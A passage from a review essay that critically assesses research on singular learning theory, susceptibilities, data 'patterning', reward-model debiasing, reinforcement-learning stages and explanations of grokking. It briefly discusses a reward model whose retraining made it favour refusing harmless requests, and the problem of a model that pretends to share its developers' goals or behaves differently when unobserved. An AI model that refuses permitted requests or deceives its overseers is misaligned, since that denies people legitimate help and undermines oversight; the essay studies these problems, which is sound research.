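For example, suppose three settings of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and raise the loss on one token by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Then ΔL rises by 0.09, 0.18 and 0.27, its covariance with φ is 0.0006, and χ = −0.0006. Disturbing the head harms this prediction more than most, which suggests the head helps make it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the loss on the token had fallen instead, χ would have been positive, which they call "suppression" because the head seems to make that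 token less likely.

### What they revealed in small language models

Baker and colleagues measured all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter language model from the earlier experiments, using 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the measurements. The first component accounted for 95.3% of the variation in the first layer and 99.1% in the second, so the heads within a layer respond to most tokens in nearly the same way.

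The second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. But according to Wang and Murfet, when the measurements for each head are put on the same scale, this component separates the induction heads, and the first-layer heads that work with them, from the rest. The separation appeared in models trained from different random starting points. The same component also distinguishes sequences that repeat something from earlier in the text.

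Researchers already knew about this circuit, so finding it again was a check on the method. Baker and colleagues also found that susceptibilities hardly correlate with the loss on each token or with the damage from disabling a head, so they measure something that neither of those captures. They found no simple relation to the "suppression neurons" that other interpretability researchers had described, so "suppression" may mean different things in the two lines of work.

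*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), by Wang, Baker, Gordon and Murfet, turns the measurements into pictures. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, and a method called UMAP places tokens with similar values close together on a flat map. The team compared the map's shape to an animal's body. The body thickened as the induction circuit formed, and it had a "spacing fin" made up of spaces and line breaks that follow long runs of other spaces.

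Wang and Murfet later tested whether such features depend on the data. When they trained a new model on text with every run of spaces shortened to a single space, the fin broke up. When they instead replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a new fin for brackets formed. The map therefore reflects some of what a model has learned, though in these cases a person could have seen this by reading the training text.

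In 2026, Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by susceptibility in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They compared the groups with features from sparse autoencoders, an established tool for splitting a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Wang and Murfet report that half of the groups matched autoencoder features from the larger Pythia-70M. The overlap is evidence that the groups are meaningful, and also that the existing tool can find many of them. The unmatched groups could be new discoveries or noise.

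### Influence functions, standard and Bayesian

Statisticians have long asked how one training example affects a model. The standard answer, the influence function, dates from about 1980. If an example z gets slightly more weight in training, an observable φ changes at a rate of

−(1/n) · ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z

where ∇ℓ_z is the slope of the loss on that example and H is the Hessian of the training loss, which describes its curvature. The formula works by predicting where the bottom of the loss will move. It needs the inverse of H, which does not exist if the loss is flat in some direction, as it is in singular models. Practitioners usually deal with this by adding a small constant to H, known as damping, and by approximating H in large networks.

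The Bayesian influence function, which Kreer and colleagues brought to neural networks in 2025, replaces this formula with

−β · Cov(φ, ℓ_z)

It requires no inverse and can reflect the shape of the loss beyond its curvature at one point. It is the susceptibility to a single example, apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of the average loss.

If the loss around w* is exactly quadratic and φ and ℓ_z are nearly linear over the sampler's range, the posterior is a Gaussian with covariance matrix H⁻¹/(nβ), and the Bayesian formula reduces to the standard one. The pull towards w* changes the matrix to (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, which has the same effect as damping. The Bayesian version can therefore give a substantially different answer only if, within the sampler's range, the loss is not close to quadratic or one of the two quantities is not close to linear.

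The idea behind it is also older than its use in alignment research. The statistician Paul Gustafson published the same derivative in 1996 under the name "local case sensitivity". The researchers around Timaeus added observables that refer to a network's internal parts and a sampler that works on large networks.

### Patterning

If χ predicts how a change in the data affects a network's structure, its inverse should give the change that produces a desired structure. Wang and Murfet turned this idea into a method for patterning. They collect the averages of several observables into a list μ and the possible changes in the data into a list h. For small changes,

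dμ = χ dh

where each row of χ belongs to an observable and each column to a kind of data. To reach a target dμ, they use

dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. A network usually has many more training examples than observables, so many different changes would reach the same target. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest of them.

For example, with two structures, two kinds of data and χ = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], one more unit of the first kind of data raises the first structure's measurement by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. One more unit of the second kind raises both by 1. A target of (0, 1) means raising the second measurement by 1 without changing the first. Adding one unit of the second kind of data raises both measurements, and removing half a unit of the first kind cancels the rise in the first, so dh = (−0.5, 1).

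In the same example, the method would be fragile if the last entry of χ were 0.1 instead of 1. The answer would then be (−5, 10), because a weak response requires a large change, and the linear equation may not hold for a change that large. Errors in χ would also matter more. If the true entry were 0.2, the same data would move the second structure twice as far as intended.

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the induction circuit. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most closely linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four language models with each weighting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and were stronger, and models with a weight of 4 often had three, instead of the usual one or two. Giving these tokens a weight of 0 also changed how the models responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets,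 so the intervention wasn't perfectly targeted.

This result is fairly weak evidence for the method. Induction heads work by exploiting repetition, so anyone who understood them could have guessed that they would not form if the model learned nothing from repeated sequences. But the calculation shows that researchers can find the relevant tokens from measurements, which would be more valuable for a circuit whose purpose nobody knew.

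### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment is closer to the problem of alignment, because two different solutions behave identically on the training data. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. The two methods give different answers only on the excluded strings, which a model that counts accepts.

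Both solutions have zero loss, so according to the theory a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet tried to change which solution has the lower coefficient. Using 30 models that ranged from counting to nesting, they measured each training string's effects on the two coefficients, called its susceptibilities. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change to the data is proportional to the difference between a string's two susceptibilities.

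Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings would be correct without the two extra closing brackets at the end, and they raise the coefficient of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings have two extra opening brackets or two extra closing brackets, and tend to close brackets before opening them. The researchers generated more of each kind and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

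| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

When the researchers added more "almost nested" strings to the training data, all 100 models learned to count, while adding more "almost equal" strings led more of them to check the nesting. Both shifts went in the predicted direction, even though the two solutions agree on every added string. This is impressive because the researchers chose the data using a calculation about learning coefficients, and the effect on unseen strings was large.

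The results supported the explanation less well than the prediction. "Almost nested" strings raised the coefficient of nesting models and left that of counting models about the same, as intended. "Almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the coefficient of counting models, but they lowered it for all the models, and most for the nesting models. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear equation.

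A model that shares its developers' goals and one that pretends to could also agree on every training example, so the experiment is a small version of an important problem. But Wang and Murfet already had examples of both solutions and a test to distinguish them. Nobody has a matching pair of honest and deceptive models for a real system, and a reliable test for distinguishing them would already solve much of the problem. Developers with such a test might not need patterning, just as adding some of the excluded strings to the training data could settle which solution a model learns in the bracket task. Patterning would be most useful where developers cannot collect the decisive examples, such as examples of how a model behaves when it is certain that nobody is watching.

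The effect was also limited. The successful push towards nesting raised the average from 0.31 to 0.50, which left many of the models still counting. Steering a model's values this way would also require expressing them as an observable, a number that depends on the weights. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the connection between their observables and safety properties needs further study.

### Debiasing a reward model

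The work closest to alignment practice concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during RLHF. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used patterning to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted answers. In public datasets of human preferences, people prefer the longer answer in 56 to 63% of pairs. Reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong one, which language models trained with them can exploit. The researchers treat style as a test case because they think developers who can't control something this simple are unlikely to control anything more important.

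They trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on 74,508 pairs of answers. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. On the easy split, the correct answer is longer or more formatted. On the normal split, the two answers match in style, and on the hard split, the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted. A model that scores only content should do about equally well on all three.

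The observables were the losses on the three splits. The target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on the easy split and a lower one on the other two. Patterning then gave each training pair a weight, and the researchers retrained the model with those weights. A second version of the target used 15 observables, one for each of the three splits in each of five subject areas. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

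| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, the gap between the easy and hard splits shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy rose 14.2 points on the hard split but fell 14.0 on the easy one, and it fell slightly on answers of matching style. The model therefore became less biased by style but no better at judging content. The gap vanished for ordinary chat, while results for computer code hardly changed.

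One side effect matters for safety. RM-Bench includes questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is a full answer rather than a refusal. On the easy split of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. A language model trained with this reward model might learn to refuse harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues could find the cause because every weight belongs to a specific training pair. They suspected pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of a much longer answer. There were 2,112 of these, and their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. Resetting those weights to 1 and retraining cut the fall from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on the hard split. Someone training a reward model could act on this diagnosis. The version with 15 observables avoided the collapse without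 a fix, though it lost more on RewardBench 2.

Ordinary training cannot use negative weights, so the researchers swapped the two answers in each pair that had one, which trains the model to prefer the answer that people rejected. They swapped 5.3% of the pairs in the first version and 18.1% in the second, or about 13,500 pairs. They call the swap a heuristic and are still looking for a more principled treatment.

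Without being recalculated, the weights also raised accuracy on the hard split by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter version. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different design, the gain was only 2.8 points. Transfer between sizes matters because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of Nvidia B200 processor time, and a developer could do that work on a small model.

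Other methods compete well with patterning on effort or results. SteerRM requires no training and suppresses formatting features while a reward model runs. Its best gain on the hard split was 10.3 points in its main configuration and 13.2 when it also drew on RM-Bench, though these were for different reward models. Curating the data more carefully can achieve far more. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 8 billion parameters and trained on tens of millions of preference pairs, scores 93.5% on the hard split and 97.6% on the easy one. Patterning is more attractive for a team that can't collect more data. It also did much better than a simple rule that weighted pairs only by length.

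The evaluation was not fully independent. The researchers took both the target and the main test from RM-Bench, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and the strength of the intervention. They also applied changes far larger than the linear theory covers. They say the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that their experiments showed this direction still helps when the change is this large.

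The researchers did not train a language model with the improved reward model, so the study does not show that such a model would behave better. They expect problems such as sycophancy to be harder to specify. A benchmark can vary an answer's style while keeping its content the same, but flattery is harder to separate from genuine quality. Even so, the study targeted an acknowledged defect in a standard alignment method, which brings it closer to practice than the earlier experiments.

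### The same method on physical data

The method isn't specific to alignment. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues applied it to percolation, a standard problem in physics, in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026). They filled the squares of a 16-by-16 grid at random and kept only the grids in which the filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate such grids one square at a time, at densities from 0.35 to 0.6.

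Most squares in a grid have no bearing on whether a path exists, so they dominate the loss without helping the model learn about paths. Hitchcock and colleagues measured susceptibilities only for the squares that had to be filled for the path to exist. The results suggested that the model would learn most about paths from sparse grids. They then trained new models on different mixtures, and those trained on a larger share of sparse grids learned faster. In a second system, of colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign as the network learned to handle collisions.

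This is a clean test because the prediction came before the retraining. It concerns which data a network learns from fastest, which matters to anyone who trains models. Hitchcock now works at Resolution but did the research at the University of Melbourne and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

The position paper had acknowledged that the usual theorems do not directly cover reinforcement learning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to this case. They replace the loss with the regret G, which is how far a policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. An agent may also learn from episodes that earlier versions of itself produced, so they weight each episode by how likely the policy under consideration would have been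 to produce it, relative to the policy that did. The free energy around a policy is then approximately

nG + λ log n

where n is the number of episodes. A simple policy with high regret can therefore win at first and lose to a more complex one later.

They tested this on a mouse that looks for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is often in the top-left corner and otherwise can be anywhere. Under the main settings, the mouse usually went through three phases, and the estimated learning coefficient rose with each.

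| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 runs, and the values varied considerably between runs in the later phases, with a standard deviation of 85 in the third. The rise matches the prediction, but the same transitions can be seen in the regret curve and in the mouse's behaviour. The coefficient added information only in the third phase, where it gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour stayed the same.

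The experiment is relevant to alignment because the second phase resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. A developer who stopped training there would have a mouse that pursues the corner instead of the intended goal. Elliott and colleagues argue that the optimiser need not be at fault, because an ideal Bayesian learner might also choose the simpler policy given that amount of data. The position paper made the same argument about shortcuts, but its examples only assumed that the simpler solution had the lower coefficient. Elliott and colleagues measured the coefficients in a trained agent and found that the simpler policy did have the lower one. In this environment, however, more training usually solved the problem.

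The argument has two gaps. First, the new theorem covers the best policies under a condition that holds, for instance, in environments without chance events. Misaligned policies are only locally best, and for these researchers have to verify a further condition. Second, Elliott and colleagues describe the relation between their idealised learner and gradient descent as an open challenge, so the mouse may have learned the simple policy first only because it was easier to reach.

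### An independent test on a billion-parameter model

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who developed the theory or work closely with them. In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a test on a larger model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* examines whether the theory's measurements identify the same parts of a network as experiments that disable parts of it.

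They studied all 154 copies of Pythia-1B saved during its training. The model has 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks). The task was to supply the right closing bracket in a nested string, which the final model does correctly about 60% of the time. They first used only interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components that tracks which brackets are open. Erasing the directions in which the circuit stores this information cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while erasing random directions made almost no difference.

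For each component, they then compared how much the model's predictions change when the component is disabled with the Fisher trace, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions of the component's weights. Changes in the two measures from one saved copy to the next had a median rank correlation of 0.51, after controlling for overall loss, weight size and training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components.

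Much of this agreement comes from trends that the whole network shares, so it supports the theory less than it appears to. The correlation is still 0.50 when the median effect of disabling a component replaces the effect of disabling that particular one. In addition, the Fisher trace is ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory.

Ji and colleagues therefore examined what the learning coefficient adds. They let the weights move only slightly, which left the model's predictions nearly unchanged, and compared the estimated coefficient with the value it would have if the loss were exactly quadratic. At the setting they report, the two typically differed by 0.03%. This close to the trained weights, then, the estimate is almost entirely a count of the directions in which the loss has noticeable curvature.

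This count is more specific to each component than the Fisher trace. Changes in the count correlated with changes in the effect of disabling a component at 0.47 among the 118 components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 within it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows more important by acting more strongly along directions that already matter, which does not add to the count. This is awkward for developmental interpretability, because the count is the local measure most like λ, and it performed worst on the components that carry out the task. A simpler measure, the sensitivity of the predictions to scaling a component's output up or down, correlated with the effect of disabling the component at 0.97.

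Ji and colleagues found that, under standard settings, the standard sampler does not stay close to the trained weights. It moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected the pull and hardly the loss. Beyond curvature, the standard estimate mainly measured how steeply the loss rises far from the trained weights. That trend is shared across the network and does not identify a component's role. However, as the model learned to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket, the standard estimate tracked this development at 0.46, while the local measures missed it.

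The test covers one model and one artificial task. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between a component's estimated coefficient and the effect of disabling it fell from 0.64 to 0.16 in the final model, though the researchers had not identified the circuit on such text. The results make it doubtful that the estimates measure λ in large transformers, but they don't contradict the earlier finding that the coefficient marks stages of learning in small ones.

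Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampler, so the doubt extends to them. It affects the retraining experiments less, because researchers can measure whether the new weights reduce a reward model's bias, however they obtained those weights. How much of the credit belongs to singular learning theory remains uncertain. In the reward-model study, the pull was strong enough to outweigh the loss in every direction with a curvature below about 167. If most directions are flatter than that, a susceptibility is roughly −(∇φ·∇ℓ_z)/γ. That formula needs only two slopes, which take much less computation than sampling. Standard influence functions might then have picked out similar training pairs. Wang and colleagues compared their weights with a rule based on length, but not with influence functions.

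## Later explanations of grokking, to 2026

Researchers have studied grokking both with and without the alignment label, often in the same small networks, so the two kinds of research can be compared fairly directly. Many general machine-learning researchers took up grokking after 2022, mostly to learn why generalisation comes so late and so suddenly.

### From lazy training to feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trace the delay to what a network learns first. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model:

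f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the random starting point. The slopes ∇f(w₀, x) act as fixed features of the input x, and training only adjusts how the network combines them. That can be enough to fit the training examples, but if the random features don't suit the task, the network does badly on new examples. In "rich" training the weights move far enough to change the features, and the network can generalise. Grokking happens when training starts out lazy and becomes rich late.

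One way to control this is to multiply the network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, tiny changes in the weights change the output a lot, so the network can fit its data without learning new features. Kumar and colleagues tried this on a network learning a quadratic function of D inputs. This task takes roughly D² examples with fixed features but roughly D with learned features, so for training sets between those sizes, only a network that changes its features will generalise. Increasing the constant lengthened the delay, and decreasing it removed grokking. A smaller constant also removed grokking from the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered.

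The same paper weakens explanations that rely on shrinking weights, including that of Varma and colleagues. In it, a small network trained without weight decay grokked modular addition while its weights grew. According to Kumar and colleagues, large starting weights lead to grokking because they make training lazy. The role of weight size isn't entirely settled. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes its causal link to delayed generalisation as unclear.

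### Why the jump is sudden

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that the change can be sharp. They study an idealised class of networks that start with large weights, s times the usual size, and train with a small weight decay of strength ρ. Early in training, the optimiser favours a lazy solution. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the starting weights, so that after time t their scale is about s·e^(−ρt). Lazy training stops being enough when this scale falls to about 1, which happens at

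t ≈ (1/ρ) log s

After that, the optimiser tends towards a solution with a wide margin, a large gap between the scores of right and wrong answers relative to the size of the weights. With ρ = 0.0001, the switch comes at about time 46,000 for s = 100 and about 69,000 for s = 1,000. The proof shows that as s grows, the switch takes up a smaller fraction of the wait. In experiments on modular addition, larger starting weights and weaker decay both delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

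On this argument, the later solution could also be the worse one. Lyu and colleagues built a task where the early solution generalises and the later one doesn't. The network reached perfect accuracy on training and test data, then suddenly lost much of its test accuracy as training continued on the same examples. They call this "misgrokking". It differs from ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues produced by cutting the training data. Misgrokking is arguably closer to a safety problem than grokking is, because a developer who tested the model before the drop would have been wrongly reassured. Lyu and colleagues described it in a mathematical study of optimisers, which they motivate in the introduction by the puzzle of generalisation.

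### Rounding errors

Grokking often seems to need weight decay, which is odd if networks can leave lazy training without it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this by the limits of computer arithmetic. The softmax function turns a network's logits into probabilities. Once the network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits, which doesn't change its answers. At the usual 32-bit precision, the probability of the right answer rounds to exactly 1 when the combined probability of all the other answers falls below about one in 17 million. The gradient for the right answer's logit then becomes zero, and learning can stop before the network has generalised.

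Three interventions support this explanation. With higher precision in the softmax, test accuracy kept rising for longer. When the team replaced the softmax's exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay in cases where they had been stuck at chance. Finally, the team removed the part of each gradient step that points along the current weights and mostly scales up the logits. This eliminated the delay, and a transformer learning subtraction reached full test accuracy within 400 steps.

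Grokking also depended on how the team encoded the numbers. When they gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own symbol, memorising became harder and training and test accuracy rose together, so addition itself doesn't cause the delay.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) corrected the rounding error directly. On a modular addition task from Varma and colleagues, the correction raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100% and sped up grokking. On a harder task without weight decay, the standard calculation caused a spike in the loss that cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while accuracy with the corrected version rose to 85%. Networks still grokked after the correction, so rounding can disrupt generalisation but is not the basic cause of the delay. The rounding error also does not undermine the earlier work of Nanda and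 Varma, since both teams had used 64-bit precision to limit it. Barron and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, add that the extreme confidence that causes the error is uncommon in standard large-scale training.

### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking with kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. Kernel machines cannot learn features on their own, so the team added a method for learning them. They fitted the machine exactly to the training data, found the input directions that most affected its predictions, stretched the inputs along those directions, and fitted it again.

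On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round. Test loss and test accuracy hardly changed for about eight rounds, and then accuracy rose quickly to 100%. During the flat period, the matrix that stretches the inputs gradually developed diagonal stripes. When the team transformed the inputs with random matrices that had such stripes, ordinary kernel machines learned the task easily, so the stripes appear to be what matters.

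Most of these accounts are compatible because they explain different parts of one process. Kumar and Lyu agree that a network first finds a lazy solution and later learns features. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) divides the process into the same two phases, one fast and one slow, and suggests that weight decay can trigger or accelerate the switch. *Position* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of a badly chosen starting point. Rounding errors explain why some networks never make the switch.

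Varma and colleagues' theory partly holds up. Their efficient circuits produce large logits from small weights, which is nearly the same as having a wide margin in Lyu's sense. But a network can grok without its weights shrinking. Grokking doesn't require gradient descent or a softmax either, since the kernel machines used neither. Like the neural networks, the kernel machines fit the training data before they have learned suitable features.

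### The learning coefficient of modular addition

Singular learning theory treats grokking as a question of which solution is preferable. Its free energy formula favours solutions with low learning coefficients, so it can explain grokking only if general solutions have lower coefficients than memorised ones.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) tested this in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, written during a weekend hackathon on the theory and alignment in Melbourne that October. They trained networks on addition modulo p for primes up to 53 and applied the estimator of Lau and colleagues. The estimated coefficient grew as about 8p. They also trained networks on random tables, which can only be memorised. For these networks, the estimate grew roughly with p², and up to p = 25 it matched the number of memorised examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant. If we ignore that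 constant, the coefficient at p = 25 is about 200 for the general solution and 500 for the memorised one, so the general solution has the lower coefficient, as the theory requires.

The size of the estimate agreed less well with the theory, which predicted 4p for the simplest network that can do the task. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggested that their networks were running at least two circuits at once. But at p = 53, the estimates stayed within about 10% of each other whether a network had four circuits or seven.

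The project persuaded some alignment writers who had doubted that the theory applied to real networks. Panickssery and Vaintrob became more confident that such methods could distinguish ways of generalising in "industry-scale neural networks" and become one of the tools used for alignment, though the networks they had tested were far smaller, with at most 8,000 neurons. A commenter on their post called it perhaps the best practical illustration of the theory, but couldn't find the point on the coefficient's curve where the network began to generalise, and suspected that the early rise only reflected the falling training loss.

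Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to explain how long a network takes to grok. The speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on an energy, and Lakkapragada proposed by analogy that the time from memorising to grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their waiting times showed a trend, but the fit was weak. Lakkapragada counts its downward slope as support, although the formula as printed implies an upward one. In a repeat on toy models of superposition, the direction of the trend depended on the rule for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada calls that test inconclusive. The analogy is also flawed because reaction speed depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states rather than on their difference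 in energy, and the experiment did not measure a barrier.

Lakkapragada also compared estimates with known coefficients. In linear networks of limited rank, the estimates followed the predicted curve, but its main terms came out 13 to 14% too small. For polynomials, which are regular models, the theory requires a coefficient of half the number of parameters, and the estimates fell below that. Lakkapragada suggests that different polynomials become identical when the inputs are confined to a short interval, but this can't be right, because two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points. The estimator is a more likely cause. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰⁰ is practically zero, so the parameter that multiplies it hardly affects the loss, and the sampler can vary it almost freely.

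In another experiment, reported in a footnote to the paper, a wide network that memorised had a lower coefficient than a generalising model of a different design, so a low coefficient alone isn't a reliable sign that a model generalises. This doesn't contradict the free energy formula, which compares solutions within a single model.

### Formulas that point the wrong way

In March 2026 Cullen and colleagues derived coefficients for a network with one layer of K hidden units, each of which squares its input. They explain grokking as the network's move from a memorising solution with a higher coefficient to a generalising one with a lower one. The main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024.

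| Solution | Formula | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalising, using all K units | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

Taken at face value, the formulas give the generalising solution the higher coefficient, but the explanation requires it to have the lower one. Cullen and colleagues describe the generalising formula as a reference value and note that a solution may effectively use fewer units. The network would have to use no more than about a third of its units for the generalising solution's coefficient to fall below even the upper limit for the memorising solution. The formulas alone therefore don't show which solution has the lower coefficient.

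The measurements support the explanation better. Across 100 runs, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed, even though the estimate used only training data. The Hessian trace followed almost the same path until the networks had finished grokking, so a simpler measure would have shown the transition too. The final coefficient grew with network width, whereas Panickssery and Vaintrob had found that network size made little difference. They used a different network design, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

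Cullen and colleagues state that the theory ranks the solutions and that the optimiser determines when a network moves between them. They identify memorising with lazy training and generalising with feature learning, so their account is compatible with Kumar's and relies on something like it to explain the timing.

### Grokking in large language models

Small networks usually grok after many passes through the same examples, but developers usually train language models on most text about once. Zhang and colleagues produced grokking in a 48-layer transformer similar to GPT-2. After it generalised, they could skip the attention heads in its middle layers with almost no loss of accuracy. The experiment shows that a large network can grok, but the task was still arithmetic modulo 97.

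Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in ten copies of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, saved during its ordinary pretraining. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, and measured generalisation on questions in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects. They report "local" grokking, where the model starts to answer certain questions reliably some time after its loss has levelled off on similar training texts. They found no single jump across the whole model. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

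Whether this is the same phenomenon depends on the definition. Since the model sees most texts only once, its loss on a text can become low before it has seen that text, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. They also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently right, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise at around that time. Ten saved copies of the model are too few to show how sudden the rise was. The study is reasonable evidence that a language model's abilities can keep improving after its loss has levelled off, but weaker evidence for the kind of jump seen in modular addition.

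### Attempts to predict the jump

Nanda and colleagues had progress measures but could not predict when the jump would come. The closest thing to a forecast of its timing is Lyu's formula, (1/ρ) log s, where s is the initial scale of the weights and ρ is the weight decay. The formula holds for idealised networks with very large initial weights.

Kumar and colleagues could tell before training whether a network was likely to grok. They measured how well its random starting features matched the right answers. Networks with a good match generalised immediately, those with a poor match never did, and those in between grokked. The measurement requires the answers to the test questions, which nobody would have for an ability that hasn't appeared yet.

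Mallinar and colleagues found two quantities that improved steadily while test loss stayed flat. One compares the matrix of input directions with that of the finished model, so it can be computed only after training. The other measures how striped the matrix is, which doesn't require the finished model but does require knowing to look for stripes. For multiplication and division, the stripes appear only when the numbers are reordered by their discrete logarithms. Nanda's measures also required knowing what to look for.

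Measuring the learning coefficient requires no such knowledge, and in the experiments of Cullen and colleagues it peaked before the networks generalised. But the Hessian trace peaked too, and no one used either peak to forecast the jump in a new run. Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, a language model divided into "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text. As OLMoE generalised, similar texts increasingly took similar routes through its experts, and measures based on these routes correlated strongly with benchmark scores. Li and colleagues present the measures as a way to monitor progress with little computation and without running the benchmarks. None of these studies predicted a new ability in a language model before it appeared.

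### With and without the alignment label

| Work | Safety purpose | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | None of its own | Changed the output scale and the starting features |
| Lyu and colleagues | None in the introduction | Proved that a sharp transition occurs |
| Prieto and colleagues | None stated | Changed the softmax and the optimiser |
| Mallinar and colleagues | None in the introduction | Reproduced grokking in kernel machines |
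| Panickssery and Vaintrob | Tools for alignment | Estimated the learning coefficient |
| Lakkapragada | A reason for studying the theory | Estimated the learning coefficient |
| Cullen and colleagues | None in the main text | Derived and estimated the learning coefficient |

Papers with and without a stated safety purpose used similar methods. Cullen and colleagues state no safety purpose in their main text, yet they studied the same task as the hackathon, with software from Timaeus. Funding doesn't reliably indicate a paper's purpose either. Prieto and colleagues had support from a British doctoral training centre in "Safe and Trusted AI" but present their work as an explanation of grokking.

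The choice of theory mattered more. Researchers who used singular learning theory mostly measured one quantity and checked whether it changed as the network generalised. Kumar and Prieto altered a suspected cause and made grokking appear or disappear, which is stronger evidence about why it happens. No study in the table involved a model with bad goals or deceptive behaviour. Safety appeared only as a motive or as a hope for later use.

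Safety research influenced the general work. Kumar, Prieto and Barron all ran experiments on the modular addition task that Nanda and colleagues had analysed, and Kumar and colleagues cite the interpretability researchers' aim of avoiding unexpected changes in a model's behaviour. But the main explanation of grokking, the account of lazy and rich training, would probably have appeared just as soon without alignment funding for learning theory. It was published in the same month as the Melbourne hackathon, with support from Harvard, the US National Science Foundation, Google and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The measurements of the learning coefficient are more plausibly something alignment work added, because they began at an alignment event and Cullen and colleagues later built on them.

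## How others have classified the work

AI safety surveys and deep learning theorists have put this research in different fields, because the surveys have mostly classified it by what it is meant to achieve and the theorists by what it studies.

### Surveys of safety research

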